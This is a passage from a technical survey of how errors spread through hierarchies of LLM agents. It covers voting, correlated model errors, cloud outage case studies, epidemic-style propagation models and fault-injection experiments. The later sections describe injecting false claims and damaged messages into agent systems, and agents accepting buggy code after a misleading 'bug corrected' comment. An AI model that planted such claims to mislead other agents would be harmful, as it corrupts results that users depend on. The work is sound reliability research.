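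Three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose Ada is in command and orders Ben to attack, but Cleo tells Ben that Ada ordered her to retreat. Either Ada gave contradictory orders or Cleo is lying, and Ben can't tell which because he receives the same messages in both cases. Adding a fourth general, Dan, resolves this. If only Cleo is lying, Ben hears "attack" from Ada and Dan and follows the majority. If Ada is the traitor, the other three honestly tell each other what she ordered, so they all have the same list of orders and make the same choice.

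This result assumes that a general can misquote another without anyone noticing. If every order carries a signature that nobody can forge, Cleo can't invent an order from Ada, and the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

In most agent hierarchies, workers report to a manager or a program that compares their answers, so 2f + 1 workers are enough to tolerate f faulty ones if the manager is reliable. The higher number, 3f + 1, applies when agents settle a question among themselves and pass on each other's claims. Signatures would help there, but only to establish who made a claim, since an honest agent can sign a wrong one.

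Agreement doesn't help with case (c) either. The generals' problem requires all loyal generals to follow the same order and, if the commander is loyal, to follow the order the commander gave. It doesn't require the order to be wise. Three finance workers that receive the name Arden Freight will agree on that company's revenue, and adding more workers wouldn't change that.

### Voting among language models

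Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, apply replication to language models in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Their system divides a task into small steps and gives each step to five agents. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar answers, and counts each answer as a vote for its group. A language model then picks the best answer from the largest group. If the vote is too close, the system adds more agents, up to thirteen.

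The name refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Patel and colleagues report that their system meets this standard with agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, making its error rate 14,700 times lower than a single agent's.

They say they treat model errors as crash faults because models don't deliberately try to defeat the vote. But a model error produces a wrong answer, whereas a crash produces none. Protocols for crash faults use 2f + 1 computers so that a majority can still communicate, and don't check whether the messages are true. Schneider's case of wrong values and a trusted voter justifies 2f + 1 agents here. It holds even if the faulty copies are malicious, as long as most copies are right and the voter is reliable.

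The voter is a weak point when answers contain numbers. Grouping by meaning correctly puts "$5M" and "5 million" together, but it may also group "revenue was 48 million euros" with "revenue was 84 million euros", since the sentences are nearly identical. A single language model would then choose between them. Comparing the revenue fields with ordinary code would avoid this.

The calculation behind the 3.4 depends even more on independence. If five agents are each wrong with probability 0.05 and their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is:

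10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

If five agents each err independently 5% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 0.12% of the time. With thirteen agents, at least seven have to be wrong, and the probability falls to about one in a million. According to an appendix, the defect rates follow directly from this formula, so the headline figure of 3.4 per million appears to be calculated rather than observed. It also doesn't match the formula, which gives 1.0 per million for thirteen agents.

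Patel and colleagues report how strongly the errors of different agents correlate. A correlation of 0 means one agent's error doesn't make another's more likely, and 1 means they always fail together. The correlation was 0.42 for agents using the same model, 0.18 when that model's answers were made more random, and about 0.08 for agents using models from different families. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time, the probability that a second agent is wrong when the first is wrong is about 13% at a correlation of 0.08 and about 45% at 0.42.

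Their paper includes a bound on the error of the whole system when the correlation is ρ:

system error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × (error of one agent)

With ρ = 0.08, this gives about 0.4% for thirteen agents, or 4,000 defects per million. For five agents it gives about 0.5%, so the other eight barely help. The bound comes from a simple model in which the agents sometimes all fail together and otherwise fail independently, and a different pattern of shared errors would produce a different number. A rate of 0.4% would still be about twelve times better than a single agent's, so the evidence is compatible with a useful improvement but not with 3.4 defects per million.

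Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This seems to be an algebra mistake. Solving their bound for the correlation ρ with thirteen agents gives a maximum of roughly 0.00005, but their formula gives one minus that number.

Their voting data also don't fit well with independent errors at a 5% rate. About 11% of steps had contested votes, such as a three-to-two split. Five independent agents with a 5% error rate would split three to two or worse only about 2.3% of the time. The agents may have been wrong more than 5% of the time, their errors may have been correlated, or the grouping may have separated answers that meant the same thing.

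Disagreement between agents is useful even when the majority isn't reliable. In one of the paper's examples, five agents split three to two on whether a security problem was critical, which prompted a person to review it. This resembles the paired processors that halt when their outputs differ. Disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that all the agents make, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct errors caused by a bias all agents share.

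### Shared mistakes

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment that tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students and graduates at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran each program on a million test inputs.

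Every program gave the right answer more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two inputs eight of them did. Independent failures would have coincided far less often, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to each other made mistakes in the same parts.

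The experiment undermines the practice of multiplying individual failure rates to predict how reliable a vote will be, which is how the Six Sigma figure was calculated. A vote among several of these programs could still be more reliable than a typical one of them.

Language models have more in common than those 27 programmers did. Reid and colleagues note in their 2025 report that even models from different companies often share training data, basic design and training methods. They give a hypothetical example of five fraud-detection agents that all run on variants of one model and all miss the same new kind of fraud. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence. Researchers have also measured such shared errors.

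*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

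This result matters more for voting than the correlation of 0.08 from Patel and colleagues. It comes from many more models, and it differs slightly in that it measures whether models that are wrong agree with each other. Three workers that report 48, 74 and 81 million produce no majority, so the manager can see that something is wrong. If two of them make the same mistake and report 48 million, they outvote the worker that read the table correctly.

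For the Arden task, using models from different companies is probably still worthwhile, because it removes some errors that copies of one model would share. But a builder can't calculate the remaining error from the number of agents alone, and has to measure how often those models make the same mistake on that kind of document. Giving one worker a different source, such as a filing with the tax authorities, could help more than having a third worker read the same table.

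### Mature software also cascades

Even ordinary distributed software, with deterministic programs and decades of engineering behind it, doesn't always keep failures contained. Three kinds of problem are relevant to agents.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes failures that users notice but monitoring systems don't detect. In one case at Microsoft's Azure cloud service, a storage server had almost run out of space, but because of a bug, the software managing the servers didn't receive this information and kept sending the server data. The server crashed and restarted, but restarting didn't free any space, so it crashed again. Eventually the system removed it, which reduced total storage and put more pressure on the other servers, and more of them crashed and were removed.

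Every containment measure in this story worked. The server restarted after each crash, and the system removed a component that kept failing. The problem was that the monitoring software and the users had different evidence of the server's condition. Case (b) has the same kind of problem, because the harness records a completed task while the supplier gets a wrong figure.

A metastable failure continues after its original cause is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80, and each program retries once if it gets no answer. A brief network fault causes many requests to fail, and the retries push the load to as many as 160 a second. The network recovers, but the service is now too busy to answer most requests in time, so the retries continue and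 keep it overloaded until someone reduces the load.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues attributed at least four of fifteen major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures. Agents that share a model provider could fail in the same way if managers replace slow workers and every replacement sends more requests to the overloaded service. Circuit breakers and strict retry limits carry over quite well to this case because the failure involves delays and refused requests rather than wrong answers.

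The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services combined several of these problems. According to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began in the Northern Virginia region late in the evening of October 19, Pacific time. DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services use. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses.

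Amazon used two kinds of program to keep DynamoDB's directory entries up to date. A planner regularly produced new lists of addresses, and three enactors, each in a separate group of data centers, put the lists into effect. The three enactors worked independently so that the loss of one wouldn't matter. The failure developed in four steps:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, and then ran into unusual delays.
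2. Meanwhile, a second enactor put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting old plans.
3. The delayed enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second enactor's cleanup deleted that old plan, which removed every address from DynamoDB's main entry for the region.

The directory entry for the database was now empty, though the database was still working. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no enactor could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand. Customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m., almost three hours after the trouble started.

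Restoring DynamoDB didn't end the outage. The software that manages the physical servers behind EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers, needs regular contact with each server and relies on DynamoDB for its checks. Many of these connections expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, there were so many to restore that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failed attempt added work to the queue. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely fits the description of a metastable failure. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the management computers.

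Later that morning, health checks on Amazon's network load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, began to fail for healthy servers. New servers had been put into use before they received their network settings, and the automatic system kept removing capacity and putting it back. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36. EC2 did not return to normal until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after the database had recovered.

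The three enactors protected against one of them crashing, but not against one that kept working on outdated information. Having several enactors also made the collision possible. Agents are at least as exposed to this problem. A manager might check a shared file, spend ten minutes on a long answer, and then overwrite changes that another agent made in the meantime. A program can prevent this by checking the file's version again at the moment of writing, an old technique that works whether or not the writer is a language model.

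### Which assumptions hold for agents

How well a technique carries over depends mainly on whether software can detect the failure without understanding a report's content. The table assumes that workers return ordinary text or simple fields and may share a model.

| Technique | Assumption | Does it hold for agents? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop component | A faulty component halts before anyone sees a wrong result | Only for some crashes | A model that makes a mistake usually continues and delivers a normal-looking report |
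| Supervision and restart | Failures are visible, and a fresh start removes the cause | Partly | A new context removes confusing material, but the model and the brief stay the same |
| Timeout | A healthy component answers within a predictable time | Partly | The harness notices silence, but the length of agent tasks varies widely |
| Circuit breaker | Software can recognize and count failed calls | Yes for tools and model services that return errors | A wrong answer counts as a successful call |
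| Bulkhead | The compartments share nothing else that matters | Yes for budgets and files | Reports still cross the boundary, and the agents may share a model |
| Idempotent retry | A retry is recognizably the same request | Yes, if the harness assigns the key | A replacement agent may word or calculate its request differently |
| f + 1 copies | Faulty copies only stop | No for wrong values | The system might use the one report that is wrong |
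| 2f + 1 copies and a vote | At most f copies are wrong, and the voter is reliable | Partly | Models share mistakes, and text answers are hard to compare |
| 3f + 1 copies without a trusted voter | At most f participants are faulty | Partly | Agents can agree on a false claim or carry out a wrong brief correctly |

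## Mathematical models of errors moving through a hierarchy

A short calculation shows how much a series of boundaries might stop. Suppose an error has to cross k boundaries to reach the final answer, and the check at each one catches it with probability d. If the checks work independently, the probability that the error gets through all of them is:

(1 − d)^k

With three boundaries and checks that each catch half of the errors, 12.5% of errors get through. But some errors may be invisible to every check, for instance because all the agents run on models that misread the same table. If a share c of errors is invisible in this way, the proportion that gets through is:

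c + (1 − c)(1 − d)^k

With c = 0.3, this comes to 38.75%, about three times as much.

| Boundaries | No invisible errors | 30% of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 38.75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30.1% |

Adding layers helps a lot in the middle column but very little in the right-hand one, because the proportion can't fall below c. These values are illustrative. In practice, c is hard to measure because errors that no check detects don't appear in a log of detected errors.

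The formula also leaves out errors that the hierarchy itself can produce as results move up. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers who vote on a yes-or-no question and report to three managers, three workers to each. Suppose two workers are wrong in each of two groups, and the third group is entirely right. If each manager passes up only its group's majority verdict, the wrong answer wins by two to one, although five of the nine workers were right. If the managers pass up vote counts instead, the right answer wins. When each worker errs independently 10% of the time, the paper's formulas give a wrong result in 0.23% of cases for verdicts and 0.09% for counts.

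### An epidemic model of a false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt a model from the study of epidemics to a single false claim that spreads among agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or relies on it. The model has two main parameters:

- **β** is the probability that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim leads its reader to adopt it too.
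- **δ** is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether through its own correction, an outside check or simple forgetting.

Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. Each agent j whose messages agent i reads passes the claim on with probability β × s_j(t). If these attempts are independent, agent i escapes all of them with a probability equal to the product of the terms 1 − β × s_j(t). The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore:

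f_i(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − β × s_j(t))

For example, suppose β is 0.6 and the finance manager reads two reports that both rely on the wrong revenue figure. The manager then adopts that figure with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

An agent has the claim in the next round if it had it already and didn't drop it, or if it didn't have it and now adopts it:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t)

While the claim is still rare, this becomes simpler. The factor 1 − s_i(t) is close to 1, and f_i(t) is close to β times the sum of the s_j(t). Whether the claim then grows depends on who reads whom. Xie and colleagues record this in a matrix A, which has a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j. The spectral radius of the matrix, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Roughly speaking, it is the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network multiplies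 with each additional step. The claim grows by a factor of about (1 − δ) + βρ(A) per round, so it spreads if:

βρ(A) > δ

For a manager that exchanges messages with n − 1 workers, the spectral radius is √(n − 1). A claim can go from the manager to any of the n − 1 workers and back, so the number of routes multiplies by n − 1 every two steps. The spectral radius is 2 with four workers, and it is also 2 for the seven agents on the Arden task if briefs and reports both count as messages.

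### Why a one-way hierarchy can still fail

If messages only travel downward, no route returns to an agent it has already passed, and the spectral radius is zero. The growth condition then becomes 0 > δ, which is never true, so a strictly one-way tree looks safe for any β.

An error can nevertheless reach every agent in the three-layer hierarchy after two steps. The growth condition concerns whether an error would keep multiplying indefinitely, not how far it spreads in a few layers. Suppose the root writes the wrong company name into both of its briefs, and β is 0.92. Each manager adopts the name with probability 0.92 and each worker with probability 0.92², or about 0.85. On average, 6.2 of the seven agents end up with the error.

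Related models have a similar limitation. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), existing errors fade over time if the spectral radius of a matrix of influence between agents is below 1. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models harmful behavior as an infection and shows that the expected cascade size is finite when the reproduction number is below 1. But a finite cascade can still include every agent. In the simplest version, which has one kind of agent, a reproduction number of 0.9 gives an expected size of 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10 agents, which is more than the Arden task has.

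### What the fitted values mean

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted another agent as infected if its output contained that exact codeword.

| Arrangement | Spectral radius | β | δ | Agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager and four workers, messages both ways | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
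| One-way chain, which the paper calls "layered" | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | 0 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The growth condition is not a reliable safety test, because the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the one-way chain even though the chain's spectral radius is zero. No manager in this "layered" arrangement collects reports from several workers, so the manager with four workers is closer to the Arden task.

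β differs a lot between arrangements, from 0.37 to 0.92. A builder therefore can't measure it in one arrangement and assume that it will be the same in another. The fit is also a weak test of how an error leaves its source, because the model gives all five agents the same starting probability instead of placing the codeword with one of them.

A δ of 0.005 means that an agent with the codeword had about a 1 in 200 chance of dropping it in each round. An agent has no reason to reject a random codeword, which is neither true nor false, so this near-zero recovery rate doesn't show that agents fail to correct mistakes.

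Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of attacks that presented false claims as company policy or urgent security fixes. Recovery was again close to zero, with δ between 0 and 0.02 in six agent frameworks. The model fitted these logs less closely, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 for the codeword in the one-way chain. When the researchers inserted a false claim without such persuasive wording, it rarely reached the final result, except in one setting where it did 46.7% of the time. The recovery rate for an ordinary mistake, such as 48 million instead of 84 million, could be quite different from any of these.

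Recovering from errors can make long runs last much longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated or failed. In its illustrative example, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 in each step, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05. If a contaminated run never recovers, the average run lasts about 53 steps before it fails. If it recovers with probability 0.5 in each step, the average rises to about 390. The paper cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors, so most recovery may have to come from outside the agent.

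When δ is close to zero, almost any network with a loop satisfies the growth condition. If every agent reads every other, βρ(A) is 1.48 and δ is 0.025. The condition still held in the fits with the paper's defence switched on, though only 4% to 18% of agents had adopted the claim by the end. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

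The model is more useful for comparing the effects of errors that start in different places. For one manager and three workers, its early-growth equation gives an error in the manager about 1.7 times the weight of the same error in a worker. In tests on two frameworks, the infection rate was 100% when the error started with the manager, and 9.7% or 15.9% when it started with a worker. The model correctly predicts that errors spread more from the manager, but it greatly underestimates the difference. This is probably because it uses the same β for briefs and reports, even though workers tend to follow a brief and a manager can ignore a report.

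### What another layer loses and protects

A hierarchy can also fail by losing correct information. Rong He's September 2026 preprint compares this loss with the protection that layers give the root.

Suppose a task involves N findings and k tiers of agents summarize them on the way up. With k = 1, a single agent reads everything, while the Arden task has k = 3. Each agent receives b = N^(1/k) items. Rong He assumes that an item survives into the agent's summary with probability C / b^a. Here C is the probability that an item survives when it is the only one, and the exponent a describes how much crowding reduces that probability. (The preprint writes this exponent as δ, but it has nothing to do with the recovery rate above.)

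To reach the final answer, an item has to survive k summaries. The probability of that is C^k / b^(ak), which equals C^k / N^a because b^k = N. There are N items, so the expected number that survive is C^k × N^(1−a). Workers can also misunderstand what their managers want. If each brief works as intended with probability μ, the full formula is:

yield = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−a)

In this model, dividing a task does not preserve more information, although people often argue that it does because each agent has less to read. Smaller batches lose less at each step, but they require more steps, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each extra tier still adds a loss of C × μ.

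Rong He estimated the three constants from existing logs:

- **C = 0.571.** In 550 cases, a research agent's search returned a single result. After a correction for chance matches, the agent's next message mentioned that result 57.1% of the time.
- **a = 0.34.** This comes from 98,768 web addresses that turned up in 600 research runs. The fuller an agent's context was when an address arrived, the less likely the agent was ever to use it.
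- **μ = 0.939.** This comes from 1,012 multi-agent runs that other researchers had labeled for coordination failures. About one brief in sixteen went off target. At that rate, at least one of the six briefs in the Arden task would go wrong 31% of the time.

Each extra tier therefore keeps only about 54% of the findings. But C comes from agents deciding what to do with search results, some of which were probably useless, rather than from workers reporting to managers. A worker that writes a careful report might keep much more of what matters. The estimate of μ depends on essentially one framework, because the number of briefs varied too little in most of the others.

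The benefit of depth is that the root reads less. The number of items entering its context falls from N to N^(1/k). If each item is wrong with probability ε, the root's context contains no errors with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)). For 64 findings and an error rate of 2%, the formulas give:

| Tiers | Findings that reach the answer | Items the root reads | Probability that the root reads no error |
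|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 64 | 27% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 8 | 85% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4 | 92% |

Rong He multiplies the yield by this probability to find the best depth, which is two tiers in this example. For tasks of realistic size, the best depth is two or three tiers, according to the preprint.

### When the worker has already reported the error

The last column of that table assumes that a worker's report is no more likely to be wrong than a single item. That assumption no longer holds once workers report their errors.

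Suppose each wrong item has a probability h of getting into the worker's report. With two tiers, the root reads eight reports that together draw on all 64 items. The probability that none of the reports contains a wrong item is (1 − 0.02h)^64. If workers leave out every wrong item, h is 0 and no wrong item reaches the root. If they report every wrong item, h is 1 and the probability is 27%, the same as for a single agent that reads all 64 items.

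Workers that can't recognize errors would pass on wrong items as often as correct ones. At Rong He's measured rates, an agent with eight items has about a 28% chance of keeping each one. Setting h to 0.28 gives the root a 70% chance of reading no error, compared with 85% in the original model. That is still much better than 27%, but the improvement comes from discarding correct and wrong findings alike, and 2% of the findings that reach the root are still wrong.

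In case (b), h is close to 1 because revenue is exactly what the brief asks for.

Rong He also compared the model with how people use coding agents. Only 7.8% of 7,244 sessions ever started a subagent, and none had more than two layers. When the calculation includes the cost of tokens, two tiers deliver more findings than one for the same money only above about 403 findings. With that threshold, the predicted share of sessions worth delegating is in roughly the same range as the observed share. But if ε is set to 4.6%, the rate at which tools return errors, delegating is almost always the better choice under the model. To match what people do, ε would have to be below about 0.01%. Rong He thinks the mismatch more likely arises because a single wrong item counts as a total failure in the model, when an agent can often still do its task.

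### Predicting the final error from local measurements

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). It measures how each agent responds to an error and combines these measurements into a prediction for the whole system.

The method works like this:

1. Run the same question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted.
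2. Have another language model score, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.
3. For each agent, estimate how changes in earlier agents' outputs affect its input, and how changes in its input affect its output.
4. For a new question, measure only the change at the point where the error enters, and multiply the estimated effects along every route to the final answer.

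In a simplified example with one score and invented numbers, an error changes the revenue worker's input by 1.0 and its output by 0.8. The debt worker's report stays the same, so the finance manager's input changes by only half of that 0.8, or 0.4. The manager's output changes by 0.9 times as much as its input, or 0.36. If the root responds as the finance manager does, the predicted change in the final answer is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.16. If the competitor worker also took the figure from a shared fact sheet, REPA would add the error's effect through that worker.

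REPA treats each call to an agent as a separate step, so even a back-and-forth conversation becomes a finite set of one-way routes. It therefore doesn't need a growth condition, and it can estimate how much of an error reaches the answer in a one-way hierarchy, which the spectral radius can't do.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require information from several documents, using three Qwen language models and six arrangements of agents, one of them hierarchical. Their main measure was a rank correlation, which equals 1 if the method perfectly ranks the test conditions from least to most affected by the error. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression from the inserted error to the final change that ignored the steps in between.

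REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. In a wider test on ten sets of questions, the average error varied by subject, from 0.02 for questions about DNA to 0.49 for the worst set. REPA may therefore help a builder find the conditions in which a system is most vulnerable, but it can't reliably predict how vulnerable the system is.

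The scores measure changes in content, so a large score doesn't necessarily mean that the final answer is wrong. The researchers also gave the scoring model information about which error they had inserted. They instructed it to ignore this information, but it could still have influenced the scores. Yu and colleagues estimated each agent's responses separately for each arrangement, so the results don't show that measurements of a worker in one hierarchy can predict its effect in another.

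Across the three language models in the tests, an error that entered through one agent lowered accuracy by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, while an error in material that all the relevant agents received lowered it by about 16 to 27 points. The arrangements apparently limited the effect of many local errors but protected much less against errors with a common cause.

Yu and colleagues also used paired runs to find a faulty agent, comparing a normal run with one in which they had disabled an agent. A version of REPA identified the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agents whose own output had changed most. But the disabled agent returned a placeholder message that no answer was available, and a plausible wrong figure would probably be harder to trace.

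### A bound on error amplification

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives a limit on how much a group of agents can increase the risk of failure. Suppose n workers each do a different part of a task, and each gets its part wrong with probability p. Banu defines the amplification factor as the probability that the whole task fails, divided by p. Without a manager checking the parts, the factor is at most n. If a manager detects each error with probability d, the factor is at most n(1 − d).

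An error survives if a worker makes it and the manager misses it, which has probability p(1 − d). If errors are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n. This can't exceed the sum of the n individual probabilities, np(1 − d), and dividing by p gives the bound n(1 − d).

In Banu's example, three workers write parts of a software change and each is wrong 10% of the time. Without a reviewer, the change fails 27.1% of the time. Adding one that catches half of the errors reduces this to about 14.3%.

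The bound makes several assumptions:

- **Worker errors are independent.** The exact percentages depend on this, but the upper bound doesn't, because the probability that at least one error survives never exceeds the sum of the individual probabilities.
- **Any surviving error ruins the whole result.** This suits a program that won't run if one part is broken. For a credit report it is too strict, since a wrong footnote matters less than a wrong revenue figure.
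- **The manager detects errors at a constant rate.** This is the hardest assumption to defend. Banu expects a manager to find errors by comparing the workers' outputs with each other and with the task. If two workers make the same mistake, comparing them may reveal nothing, and for the Arden Freight error in case (c) the finance manager's detection rate could be close to zero.

The model also leaves out the manager's own mistakes. In the software example, if the reviewer introduced an error in 15% of runs, those errors would cancel the entire benefit of catching half of the workers' errors.

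An amplification factor of n compares the failure rate of the whole task with that of one part, so it does not show that dividing work among agents is harmful. A single agent that did all three parts with the same error rate per part would also fail 27.1% of the time.

Banu compares the bound with *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, an empirical study that reported amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. The bound would also suggest higher amplification for independent agents, but Banu warns against inserting these numbers into the formula because the study defined amplification differently. For example, the bound for a team of four independent agents would be 4, far below 17.2.

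## Experiments with a failing worker or a damaged message

The models in the previous section require measurements of how agents respond to errors, which fault injection can provide. Researchers deliberately introduce a fault and compare the result with a normal run, so they know where the error started. Two large experiments of this kind produced seemingly contradictory results, mostly because their designs differed. In one, hierarchical systems coped with a faulty worker better than other systems did. In the other, a hierarchical system failed almost every time the researchers damaged a message.

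### A faulty worker in six systems

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing systems on four tasks. The agents wrote short programs, solved trick arithmetic questions, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Each task is scored from 0 to 100. The agents used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both much weaker than current models.

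The researchers made one agent in each system faulty, using two methods:

- **AutoTransform** rewrites an agent's instructions so that it still does its job but adds errors that are hard to notice. This simulates a failing worker.
- **AutoInject** leaves the agent as it is and changes its messages before other agents read them. By default, it puts errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message. This simulates damaged messages.

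The six systems had three kinds of structure. In the linear systems, each agent passes its work to the next; in the flat ones, agents talk back and forth as equals; and in the hierarchical ones, a higher-level agent oversees the others. The faults lowered the average score by 23.7 points in the linear systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 5.5 in the hierarchical ones. The order was the same for both models and both methods.

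The paper's abstract gives these drops as percentages, but they are points on the 100-point scale. Its conclusion gives different numbers for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2%. These match the relative drops with GPT-3.5, where the average score fell from 53.0 to 46.6 with AutoTransform and to 48.1 with AutoInject.

Even with a faulty worker, the hierarchical systems did about as well as a healthy single agent, which scored 48.0 with GPT-3.5. They also lost the least when Huang and colleagues repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In that test, the hierarchical systems lost 9.2 points with AutoTransform and 20.5 with AutoInject, while the other structures lost at least 35.

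But the comparison between structures depends on very few systems. Two of the six only write code, so on the other three tasks MetaGPT alone represents the linear structure and Camel alone represents the flat one. The systems also differ in size, so one faulty agent is half of Camel but a fifth of MetaGPT.

The results for individual systems suggest that structure isn't the whole explanation. These are the scores for writing code with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject:

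| System | Structure | Without faults | With faults | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |

AgentVerse, which is hierarchical, lost exactly as many points as MetaGPT, which is linear, although AgentVerse started from a higher score. Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) stands out. Its two debaters work on the same question, and a judge decides between them. Only one debater is faulty, so the judge also sees an answer from a healthy one. AgentVerse has roles such as planner, solver and critic, which looks more like a single attempt under review.

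Huang and colleagues similarly attribute the strength of hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees "various versions of the answer" from several agents doing the same subtask.

Each of the four workers in the Arden hierarchy has a different job, so copying MAD would mean giving the finance manager two revenue workers. The systems in this experiment also passed messages on without summarizing them, so MAD's judge could read the debaters' messages in full, while the root in the Arden task gets only half a page from each manager. The 5.5-point drop is therefore weak evidence about hierarchies that divide the work and condense the results.

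### Conspicuous errors do less harm

Huang and colleagues also compared syntactic and semantic errors in code. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language, so the program usually won't run, which resembles a crash. A semantic error, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0, lets the program run but makes it do the wrong thing, which resembles returning a wrong value.

Across the six systems, the average score fell from 64.7 to 47.8 with syntactic errors and to 39.2 with semantic ones. The contrast was greatest in Self-collaboration, which runs its code through an external compiler. Syntactic errors lowered its score by 0.6 points and semantic errors by 35.3. This system has no manager and no second attempt at the code, and it needed neither to withstand errors that a compiler can detect.

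Not every system detected errors this well. SPP and AgentVerse each lost about six points more from syntactic errors than from semantic ones, so an error that software could easily detect may still do harm if the system doesn't check for it.

Larger errors can also be easier to catch. When AutoInject changed one message in five, raising the share of faulty lines from 20% to 40% lowered the average score from 60.6 to 53.1. Raising the share to 60% made no further difference to the average, and three of the systems improved. The researchers attribute this to other agents noticing the heavily damaged messages and asking for corrections.

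Some systems did better with faults than without them. In one run, AutoInject added an error to a Fibonacci program that already contained a bug. A second agent noticed the new error and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. A change in the final score therefore combines the harm from an error with the benefit of any extra checking it causes.

False assurances could also lead agents to accept errors. In an example from Huang and colleagues, agents caught a bug in a program without comments but accepted the same code when a comment said the bug had been corrected. The researchers report that such comments could mislead all six systems. In the Arden task, a revenue worker that writes "checked against the accounts" beside the figure of 48 million could make the finance manager less likely to question it.

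The size of the drop also depends on the task. Faults lowered scores by 22.6 points in writing code and 9.9 in arithmetic, but only 5.4 in judging answers and 4.7 in translation. One wrong line can break a program, while a wrong sentence may barely change a translation's score. A small drop can therefore mean that the score isn't sensitive to the error, not that the system contained it.

### Damaged messages in three workflows

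Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found almost the opposite ranking. They did more than 29,000 runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash and two versions of Qwen on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. They concentrated on messages between agents, while MAS-FIRE, an earlier fault-injection framework that Jia, Deng and colleagues released in February 2026, includes communication faults in a broader catalog.

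They built three workflows:

- **Sequential:** a planner briefs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
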